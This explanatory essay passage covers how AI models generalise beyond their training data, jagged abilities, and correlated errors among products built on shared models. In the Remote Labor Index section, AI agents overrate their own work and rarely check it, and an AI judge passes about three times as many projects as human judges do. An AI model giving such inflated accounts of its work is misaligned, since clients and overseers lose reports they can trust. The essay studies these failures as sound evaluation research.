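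Suppose the method worked perfectly on the pneumonia data, so that the network's internal picture of its patients had the same distribution at Mount Sinai and the NIH. Any rule that used only this picture would have to flag the same share of patients at both hospitals, but pneumonia occurred in 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that flagged 1.2% would be wrong about at least 33% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, and a rule that flagged 34.2% would be wrong about at least 33% of the NIH's. For any share in between, the two hospitals' error rates would still add up to at least 33 points, so λ is at least 33 points. The method makes sense when outcomes are about equally common everywhere, but it can do harm when they aren't. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that two gentler corrections, evening out the colours of tissue stains and adjusting the models' output for each hospital, did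 not eliminate the losses between centres, even in combination.

A hospital can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a network on its own patients, but this takes a lot of labeling when the disease is rare. At the NIH's rate of pneumonia, 400 X-rays would contain about five cases, too few to learn much about the ones the network misses. Doctors would have to label more than 8,000 X-rays to collect 100 cases.

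## How far broad training reaches

Doctors can't label thousands of X-rays for every hospital that wants to use a network. The companies behind large language models have instead tried collecting training data so broad that few cases should fall outside it. Their models can do far more than earlier networks could. This may be because broad data teaches a network rules that hold beyond the data, or just because it covers more cases.

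A score on an ordinary test doesn't settle which. A model's error rate is

(1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *b*

where *u* is the share of cases that the training data don't cover, *a* is the error rate on covered cases and *b* is the error rate on uncovered ones. Suppose *a* is 1%, *b* is 60% and *u* is 10%, which gives an error rate of 6.9%. Broader data might cut *u* to 2%, and the error rate would fall to about 2.2%. Better rules might instead cut *b* to 13%, and the error rate would again be 2.2%. Now suppose customers find new uses for both improved models, so that half the cases are uncovered. The model with broader data would be wrong 30.5% of the time, and the model with better rules only 7% of the time.

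### A model that solves only the hard puzzles

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these has happened in a commercial model, because they don't know what its training data contain. Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by making all the data himself. He trained a small language model only on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty square until they are in order.

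Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols for a sliding-tile puzzle, with one symbol for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each sentence starts with 16 symbols that describe the starting board, then gives the number of each tile that slides, and ends with the full stop when the puzzle is solved. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and Bhatia trained a transformer to predict the next symbol in the sentences that recorded its solutions. To play, the model receives a board and adds one move at a time.

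Before training, most of the model's moves were physically impossible. After training, Bhatia tested it on 3,000 new boards. It played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996, solved two by a different route and failed on two. Memorization can't explain this, because the model had trained on only a million of the puzzle's more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Then he gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so a check on its confidence would not have caught them.

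The training boards were random, so nearly all of them were well scrambled. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Bhatia points out that people, by contrast, learn by starting with easy puzzles and moving on to hard ones.

Every one of the million solutions in the training data passes through a nearly solved board, one move from the end, and the model almost always handled that last move correctly. But no training sentence began with such a board. A person would recognize the same board in either place, but the text presents a starting board to the model as a row of 16 symbols, while a later board is never written out and can only be derived from the starting board and all the moves since.

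Coverage therefore depends on the form in which the network receives cases, and a summary of the data by topic can badly overstate it. For example, such a summary of Bhatia's data would list a million boards one move from the solution, without showing the form in which the network received them.

The model was tiny and its data were deliberately narrow. Adding a few thousand easy boards to the data would presumably have fixed this failure. Researchers had already tried to find out, using pictures, whether broad data do more than fix such failures one at a time.

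### Photographs, drawings and CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on about 400 million pictures from the web and their captions. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture, so a user can classify a picture by giving CLIP several captions and choosing the one with the highest score. It did much better than networks trained on ImageNet at recognising objects in drawings and in unusual settings. Its success with drawings is weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of picture, because the web is full of drawings, while ImageNet has hardly any.

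*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang et al., 2022) compared several possible causes of this robustness, including the captions and the training method. It found that the main cause was the variety of the pictures, and that the others contributed little or nothing.

There is good evidence that varied training data helped CLIP by more than supplying close matches to the test pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed pictures from a large web collection until the rest were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet is, then trained CLIP again. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall.

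*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by the same group, reached a less encouraging result by removing a whole style from the training data instead of individual pictures. CLIP did much worse on drawings and paintings when it was trained without any. The researchers concluded that training on web-scale data gives only an illusion of out-of-distribution skill.

The two results need not conflict. The first experiment removed close matches but left other drawings in, while the second removed nearly all drawings. A network that has seen many drawings can recognise a new drawing of a dog without having seen one like it, much as Bhatia's model could solve new scrambled boards, but a network that has seen only photographs does less well on drawings. Broad training therefore helps a network generalise within each kind of input it covers, and much less beyond them.

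### What lies outside a language model's data

It is much harder to tell which requests fall outside a language model's training data than to tell a drawing from a photograph, partly because the model is trained on different data at different stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose judging each request separately against each stage. For example, a programming request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining data but differ from the data used later to train the model on instructions. If the model fails on that request, it has misunderstood the instruction, and more pretraining on code would be the wrong fix.

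Pretraining data is usually secret, so the comparison is often impossible anyway. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that she doesn't know how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything", especially in mathematics. By contrast, an older program that her host brings up plainly failed to transfer its skill. It played an Atari game brilliantly but had to learn all over again when someone moved the paddle a few pixels.

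The strongest case for real generality also comes from mathematics. Mitchell and her host discuss an AI solution to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem that combined two areas of mathematics in a way hardly anyone had tried. Both areas were probably in the training data, but the combination probably wasn't. The number of possible combinations quickly exceeds what any dataset can contain. A thousand topics form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so if a model often combines topics successfully, it can't be because it has seen every combination.

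Models can also fail when a question differs from the training data in several ways at once. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clinician asking about a new drug in an unfamiliar group of patients, where the facts, the patients and perhaps the form of the question are all new to the model. They cite evidence that methods designed for one kind of shift do much worse when several coincide.

Some requests are out of reach however broad the training was. Wang and colleagues call the set of inputs a model can be adjusted to handle its parameter-reachable set:

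{*x* : some weights in Θ give an expected loss of at most ε on *x*}

Here *x* is an input, Θ is the set of weights that developers could practically reach from the present ones, and ε is the largest loss they would tolerate. A question about yesterday's news falls outside the set of inputs, since neither the present weights nor the question contains the answer. The paper also places exact multiplication of very long numbers outside it. A search engine can handle the news question, and a calculator the multiplication.

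The argument is informal, although the paper calls it a proof. It depends almost entirely on which settings of the weights developers can "practically" reach, because for any single question, some setting gives the right answer by luck. The practical advice is still sound. A hospital whose model has to answer questions about newly approved drugs, for example, should connect it to a current list of them.

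### Jagged abilities

Bhatia's model is an extreme case of jaggedness, which is uneven ability across tasks that people find similarly difficult. The word comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), who wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it worked faster and better. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence".

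Mitchell used the phrase as the title of her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She mainly argues that having one skill usually predicts having similar skills in humans, but not in AI. A person who can do advanced mathematics, for example, can also do school mathematics. Language models have solved problems but failed when the same problems were reworded without changing their meaning, and have written confident summaries of books that don't exist. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he saw no easy fix.

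Her best-known example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. All the models tested did substantially worse with such details. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so "use every number" is a good shortcut until a problem includes an irrelevant one.

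The result describes models available by 2025, so people should be cautious about applying it to current ones. Asking a current model about Oliver's kiwis would prove little either way, because the problem is now famous and has probably entered the training data. A fair test would use new problems, each in two otherwise identical versions, one with an irrelevant detail and one without, and measure how often adding the detail turns a right answer into a wrong one.

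Several of Mitchell's other complaints are about tests. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the older questions were in its training data. In the Quanta interview, she describes an AI that seemed to reason well about diagrams in scientific papers, but a control experiment showed that it could answer the questions without the diagrams. AI abilities may therefore be lower and less uneven than they appear, because some tests exaggerate them.

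### Three explanations

Sparse training data is the simplest explanation for the rest. If models do well where data are plentiful and badly where they are scarce, their abilities will look uneven to people, who judge difficulty by things other than the amount of data. This explanation fits the 15 puzzle. But when the training data are secret, someone can explain any failure afterwards by saying the data must have been sparse.

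In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) looks instead at the environments where models practise. Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" when something a robot learns in simulation doesn't work in the real world. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and what it learned worked on the real robot without changes. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because the hammer shifts in the robot's hand, while the floor stays still whatever the robot does. A small error in the simulated friction can teach the robot a grip that fails in reality.

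Lee argues that office work has the same problem. A program runs by precise rules, and the proof-checking language Lean can confirm a mathematical proof automatically, so training on code and maths is nearly identical to real work in those fields. Nobody can simulate clients, colleagues and patients nearly as closely. He therefore expects AI to keep transforming programming and mathematics, but doubts that it will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028. He may be underestimating how far skills transfer, though, since experiments with reinforcement learning have found that training in one subject can improve performance in others.

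*Cognitive Dark Matter*, by Patrick Mineault, Thomas Griffiths and Sean Escola, argues that models fall short because some human abilities shape what people do but leave little trace in what they write. For example, a finished essay rarely records that its writer noticed the argument was failing and started again. Models trained on such essays may learn to write well without learning to notice when an argument is failing.

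Their example is a small web application for practising chess. In tests with leading models of late 2025, they asked for three endgames in which the player can win in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. Claude Code had loaded a chess library that could have detected the error, but didn't use it for that. Thin coverage in the training data is a poor explanation, because the web has plenty of chess and code. An exact simulator was also available.

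Mineault and his co-authors also looked for the missing ability in how success falls as tasks get longer. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. For 100 steps, that is about 37% when *p* is 0.99 and 90% when *p* is 0.999. If success falls this way, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time, since log 1.25 / log 2 = 0.32. They found a ratio of about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and 0.04 for people.

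A lower ratio means that the success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks. Suppose a worker completes half of all 16-hour tasks, and the success rate follows a Weibull curve, a standard choice in reliability engineering. At 160 hours, the success rate would be about 0.1% with a ratio of 0.32, 3% with 0.2 and 21% with 0.04. The paper attributes the human advantage to noticing and fixing mistakes.

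That may be right, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because the easy ones would keep the success rate up at long task lengths even if models never corrected their mistakes. The finding about progress is firmer. The task length at which models succeed half the time grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos, a factor of 240, while the ratio hardly changed. Models seem to have improved by making fewer mistakes per step rather than by getting better at recovering from them.

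The explanations differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | Where models should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | On rare inputs, however easy people find them | Examples of the missing cases |
| Unrealistic practice | In work that depends on people or on the physical world | Better simulators, or learning on the job |
| Abilities that leave little trace | In noticing mistakes and changing plans, whatever the subject | Records of how people think as they work |

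### Freelance work as a test

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most tests to measuring how well AI performs across real work. It consists of projects that clients paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

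| AI agent | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent at release (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Some of the rise comes from better software around the models. When the Center for AI Safety ran GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it gave each agent a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50, because it costs more to run.

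A rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year counts somewhat against a strong version of Lee's argument. No program can check whether a client will like an animation, yet models have improved quickly at making animations. But Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on more than four projects in five. Each project also comes with a written brief and a fixed set of files, and the index leaves out the phone calls and the clients who change their minds, which Lee thinks nobody can simulate.

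The index is also evidence against judging a task's difficulty for a model by how long it takes a person. Models did not succeed less often on projects that had taken professionals longer, and if anything they succeeded slightly more often. Current models finish in minutes some art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. The trouble with playtesting may be reacting fast enough to a moving screen. It is probably not a lack of simulation, since a video game is already a perfect simulation of itself.

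The Center for AI Safety found that its agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely examined it critically, which gives some support to the idea that they lack the ability to notice mistakes. Results improved when it added a separate critic agent that opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back. Since the critic was also an AI agent, the ability to find faults existed, at least in part, but the agents weren't using it until the surrounding software made them.

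### Research tasks and matters of taste

Performance is also uneven within a single line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without human help, the research tasks its staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

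Lee's explanation doesn't easily account for the gap, because both jobs are done entirely on computers in the same company, and serving code can be tested by running it. Thin coverage in the training data might explain it, since companies keep much of their best serving code private. Or such code may be harder for everyone to write, in which case part of the gap reflects ordinary difficulty rather than jaggedness. Comparing the agents with people on the same tasks would help distinguish these two explanations.

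Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship and had early access to Fable 5.2, thinks the remaining gaps have changed in kind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In his view, plain mistakes and invented facts no longer explain where the model falls short, and what does explain it is difficult to put into words.

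One of Mollick's tests was to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model made a website with a piece on each of 35 major works, and used other agents to check every fact. Several other AI models found no major errors, and neither did Mollick. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a childish game with bells to ring. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model wrote confident readings without checking what Auden had said about the poem. The model fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself.

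This closely matches the chess application, but a year later and at a much higher level of skill. Mollick admits that he can't always tell a failure of taste from a poor request, since he hadn't said at first that he wanted the course to be a pleasure. His tests are also one expert's trials of a few ambitious projects, which show what a model can do better than they show how often it makes mistakes. Simple errors would turn up over thousands of small, dull tasks. As recently as July 2026, leading models were very bad at jigsaw puzzles.

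### Whether the unevenness is closing

Many old gaps in language models' abilities have closed. Lee recalls that the models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago, and in 2026 they solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. New gaps have become visible because people now ask for more. One example is the lack of charm in a model's reconstruction of a literature course, which nobody complained about in 2022.

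Whether the remaining gaps are shrinking depends on the measure. For example, the two kinds of task behind OpenAI's 79% and 25% could improve equally in the sense that their odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by the same factor.

| Odds of success | Monitoring runs | Serving code | Difference in points | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 79% | 25% | 54 | 3.6 |
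| 7.4 times higher | 96.5% | 71.1% | 25 | 8 |
| 55 times higher | 99.5% | 94.8% | 5 | 11 |

The difference in success rates nearly disappears, while the ratio between the failure rates triples. For a manager who wants to know how much work gets done, the gap is closing, but the choice of task matters more than before to someone deciding which work to check.

OpenAI's real figures can also be read both ways. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gap between the two success rates grew from 10 percentage points to 11, but the rate on longer tasks rose from just over half the rate on shorter ones to about three quarters of it. The kinds of task also changed over those months, so some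 of the improvement may have come from staff learning what to delegate.

On balance, the unevenness in models' abilities seems to be changing more than it is shrinking. Models' weaknesses have moved from arithmetic to taste, judgement and noticing their own mistakes, where failures are harder to detect. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

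The Remote Labor Index illustrates the difficulty. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models, which had a success rate of about 3%. When it was applied to newer models, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's architectural projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, malformed block, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a client deciding whether to check the work needs the success rate itself, and the judge's figure for GPT-5.5 was almost three times the human one.

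## Failures shared by applications built on one model

The lenient AI judge may have had some of the same blind spots as the models it graded. If so, using a second AI to check the first protects a client less than it seems to. Similarly, if a hospital's model has a defect, a rival company's model may be a poor backup if it makes the same mistakes.

### How one defect reaches many products

Suppose a general-purpose model learned the wrong maximum dose for a drug during pretraining. A pharmacy's chatbot and a doctor's note-writing tool that use its weights unchanged will both give the wrong dose unless other software catches it. Fine-tuning the model on thousands of well-written appointment letters may not help, because the letters contain nothing that would correct the dose. The pathology models whose output revealed the source hospital passed that defect on to the cancer classifiers built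 on them.

Engineers first shared learning algorithms, then architectures, and then trained weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Rishi Bommasani and many co-authors, calls this trend homogenisation. By 2021, nearly all the best language systems were adaptations of a few models. Bommasani and his co-authors warn of "single points of failure", because every adapted model can inherit the flaws of the original.

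*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a crop if every field grows the same variety.

### What a second opinion is worth

Let two systems have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if they are always wrong on the same cases. Then

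P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two systems are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4% of cases (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9).

Suppose a hospital asks both systems whether each scan shows a fracture, and a doctor looks only at the scans on which they disagree.

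| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems wrong | 1% | 6.4% |
| Scans on which they disagree | 18% | 7.2% |
| First system's errors that the second contradicts | 90% | 36% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |

The correlated pair looks better to the doctor, who has fewer disagreements to settle. But the second system now fails on 64% of the cases the first one gets wrong. The hospital would do better with a cruder backup that was wrong on 20% of cases independently of the first system, since both would then fail on only 2% of cases.

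Systems that share nothing can still make correlated errors, because some cases are harder than others. If two unrelated systems each get 1% of easy scans and 19% of hard ones wrong, and half the scans are hard, both are wrong on about 1.8% of scans. That is nearly twice the 1% expected from their average error rates of 10%. Studies of shared errors therefore have to separate errors caused by shared defects from those caused by hard cases, and most can do so only roughly.

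### Whether shared parts cause shared errors

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems with common components fail the same people. They were concerned about people whom every employer or lender turns away. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. For the pair of scan readers with correlated errors, this ratio would be 6.4.

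In one set of experiments, researchers trained models to predict outcomes such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The models trained either on records of the same people or on records of different people from the same population. Error rates were nearly identical either way, but the models' failures usually coincided more when they shared records. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this difference. An audit by race would have missed it too, because failures coincided about as often as chance would predict when measured by racial group, but more often when measured by individual.

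To test the effect of sharing a foundation model, the researchers built classifiers that detected earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some used CLIP, and others used the same architecture trained from scratch. The classifiers trained from scratch failed together most, although the researchers had expected them to do so least. The researchers suspect that these classifiers had picked up the same quirks from the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader training had protected the others.

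Classifiers built on CLIP also shared more failures when developers left its weights untouched than when they fine-tuned them. With a language model, too, leaving the weights untouched led to the most shared failures. Building on the same model therefore contributed to shared failures, but it was still better than everyone using the same narrow data. These results count against the assumption that separate networks would fail independently.

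### Why rival models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another leaderboard, run by the company HuggingFace. On Helm, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

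The correlation in the formula above concerns how often two systems are wrong together, not whether they give the same wrong answer. The same wrong answer also matters for a second opinion, because it looks like confirmation, whereas two different answers would at least alert the user.

On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also matched more often. Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. They conclude that models' errors are converging as the models improve. Part of this could come from the tests, because a strong model's remaining errors fall on the hardest questions, including any with an especially tempting wrong option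 or a mistake in the answer key.

Shared mistakes also distort marking by AI. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, models weaker than that one scored too high, especially those from the same company, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests three reasons why competitors' models would make similar errors: the models train on much of the same public internet, their makers all train them further on human preferences, and nearly all of them are transformers. Models with the same data can also learn the same shortcuts. The experiments with shared records support the first reason. The other two are harder to separate, since models with the same architecture often share data or even pretrained weights.

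### Forecasts by machines and people

Spiro put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. A standard formula for how many independent forecasters *k* correlated ones are worth is

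*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For three models with an average correlation of 0.77, this gives about 1.2 (Spiro's figure is 1.3).

These correlations exaggerate how alike the models are, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters' answers scattered independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors would still correlate at 0.96 on questions that came out yes half the time. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

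Spiro also looked for signs that people were adopting the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. They also moved towards the actual outcomes, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models.

This is only weak reassurance. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it used the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was very new. Metaculus forecasters are also far more accurate than the models were, so they had little reason to copy the models. If anything, the models seem to have learned their errors from human writing. People's forecasts before ChatGPT already erred most on roughly the same topics as the models' did, though that comparison covers only five topics.

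### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the output most versions agree on. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programmers, whose programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Shared errors are therefore not unique to neural networks. But AI has revived the idea by making extra versions inexpensive to produce.

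Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They discarded programs that failed basic checks and compared which tests the remaining programs failed. If two programs each fail three tests out of ten, they would share an average of 0.9 failed tests by chance (3 × 3 / 10). If they fail the same three tests, the overlap is three standard deviations above that average. Across the study, the average overlap was about two standard deviations above chance on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on extreme ones, such as the largest input allowed.

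Voting helped a little, raising the rate of passing every test from 88% for a single program to 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. These gains were 43% to 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was 27% for three programs and 24% for five, so mixing models helped. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, no better than the best single model, which scored 0.98.

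In this study, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of the other models. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things, and weaker models share simple programming mistakes that stronger ones avoid. In one problem, 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time came from four models, and the strongest models never made that mistake.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with newer AI agents and the original task, a missile-defence program. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The main shared mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through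 all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is a real gain, but more than half of the original average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which two sound programs could easily outvote. The trios that failed at all did so on 416 inputs on average, evidently because two of their members usually had the same mistake, which voting cannot correct.

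### When every employer uses the same ranking

A shared algorithm can do harm without any sudden failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can each have good reason to rank job applicants with the same, more accurate algorithm, yet make worse hires overall than if they had ranked applicants independently.

Suppose three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm. Two firms each hire one person in turn, using independent rankings that are each correct with probability 0.5 and otherwise random. Their hires are worth 2.54 in total on average. A vendor then offers both firms a single ranking that is correct with probability 0.53. Each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, but when both use it the total falls to 2.53. If the shared ranking puts the weakest applicant first, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, whereas an independent ranking might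 have led it to hire the best applicant.

The loss in this invented example is below half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture in such a market doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Individuals may still fare badly. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to score real résumés, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been rejected everywhere because they were poor candidates for the job.

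The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who got jobs were happiest with them when all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Firms did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with the latest models from several companies. The latest models made more similar errors than a random selection did, but for the firms, accuracy mattered more than variety.

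### What training more models can fix

A vendor could try to avoid shared errors by training several models on the same data with different random seeds and giving each customer a different model. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove when this helps with yes-or-no decisions. They count a case as a joint failure when all *k* models get it wrong.

Training more models on the same data can't supply information the data lacks. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare form of a disease. A random set of 1,000 records contains no such patient with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and then every model trained on those records may miss the disease in the same people. Getting that probability below 1% takes about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, a vendor must multiply its data by a factor that grows with log(1/γ) to bring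 the chance of joint failure on a case down to γ, however it trains the models.

Extra models do help when the errors come from chance in the training itself. The proof requires a replicable learner. This means that if the seed stays the same and only the random sample of data changes, the learner gives the same answer on any particular case with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let *q* be the chance that one training run gets a case wrong, and suppose it is below one half. Then

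P(all *k* models wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)^*k*

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of data sets. With *q* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the limit is 0.3^*k*, which is 2.7% for three models and 0.24% for five, and it holds for at least 90% of data sets. It may seem odd that consistency should produce variety. But if the answer hardly depends on which data the learner happened to get, it must depend mostly on the seed, and the vendor can draw a new seed for each model. Replicable learning needs a lot of data, however, and Cohen and colleagues think that giving each model its own separate data is usually more efficient.

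Products built on the same pretrained model are more likely to fail together than products built on independently trained models. Suppose one pretrained model in ten has a blind spot for a certain case. Products built on a model with the blind spot get the case wrong 91% of the time, and products built on the others get it wrong 1% of the time, so the average is 10%. If three products used three independently trained models, the probability that all three fail would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. If they all used the same model, it would be about 7.5%. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't remove the blind spot.

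### One repair for every product

Bommasani and his co-authors also saw an advantage in homogenisation, since any improvement to a foundation model can benefit everything built on it. They didn't measure this benefit, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. If a fault appears once in 100,000 requests, it would occur about once every 100 days in a product that receives 1,000 requests a day. Across a thousand such products built on one model, it would occur about ten times a day, so the model's makers could collect examples within a week and fix the fault once for all the products.

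A thousand separate models, each with a different fault of the same rarity, would also make ten errors a day in total. But each team might wait months for its first example, and a thousand faults would need repair. A fault in the shared model is much easier to find and fix, provided that users notice the errors and report them. A wrong but plausible dose might go unreported for a long time in either case.

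A repair to the model also has to reach the applications built on it. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can update the weights for every customer on the current version. If developers have downloaded the weights, each of them has to install the new version and repeat any fine-tuning. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that nobody can ensure they do.

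### More failures, or one failure in more places

The chatbot and the note-writing tool are built on one model, so the wrong dose they both give counts as a single failure mode. Two separately trained networks might have had two. The evidence on monoculture therefore doesn't support the claim that reuse gives a network more ways to fail, and it slightly favours the shared model on the number of failure modes.

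Counting symptoms instead of causes can hide a shared failure. When Nogueira and colleagues inspected 34 faulty programs for one problem by hand, they found 16 different patterns of failed tests, most of which came from the same basic mistake. One defect in a general-purpose model could likewise look like unrelated faults to the companies using it.

Sharing a model clearly changes how failures cluster. Suppose each of 1,000 products has a 1% chance of a serious defect in a given year. On average, ten will have one, whether or not the products share a model. If the defects are independent, a small number of products will have one nearly every year, and customers can switch to a product that still works. If every defect comes from a model they all share, no product will have one in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 will fail at once.

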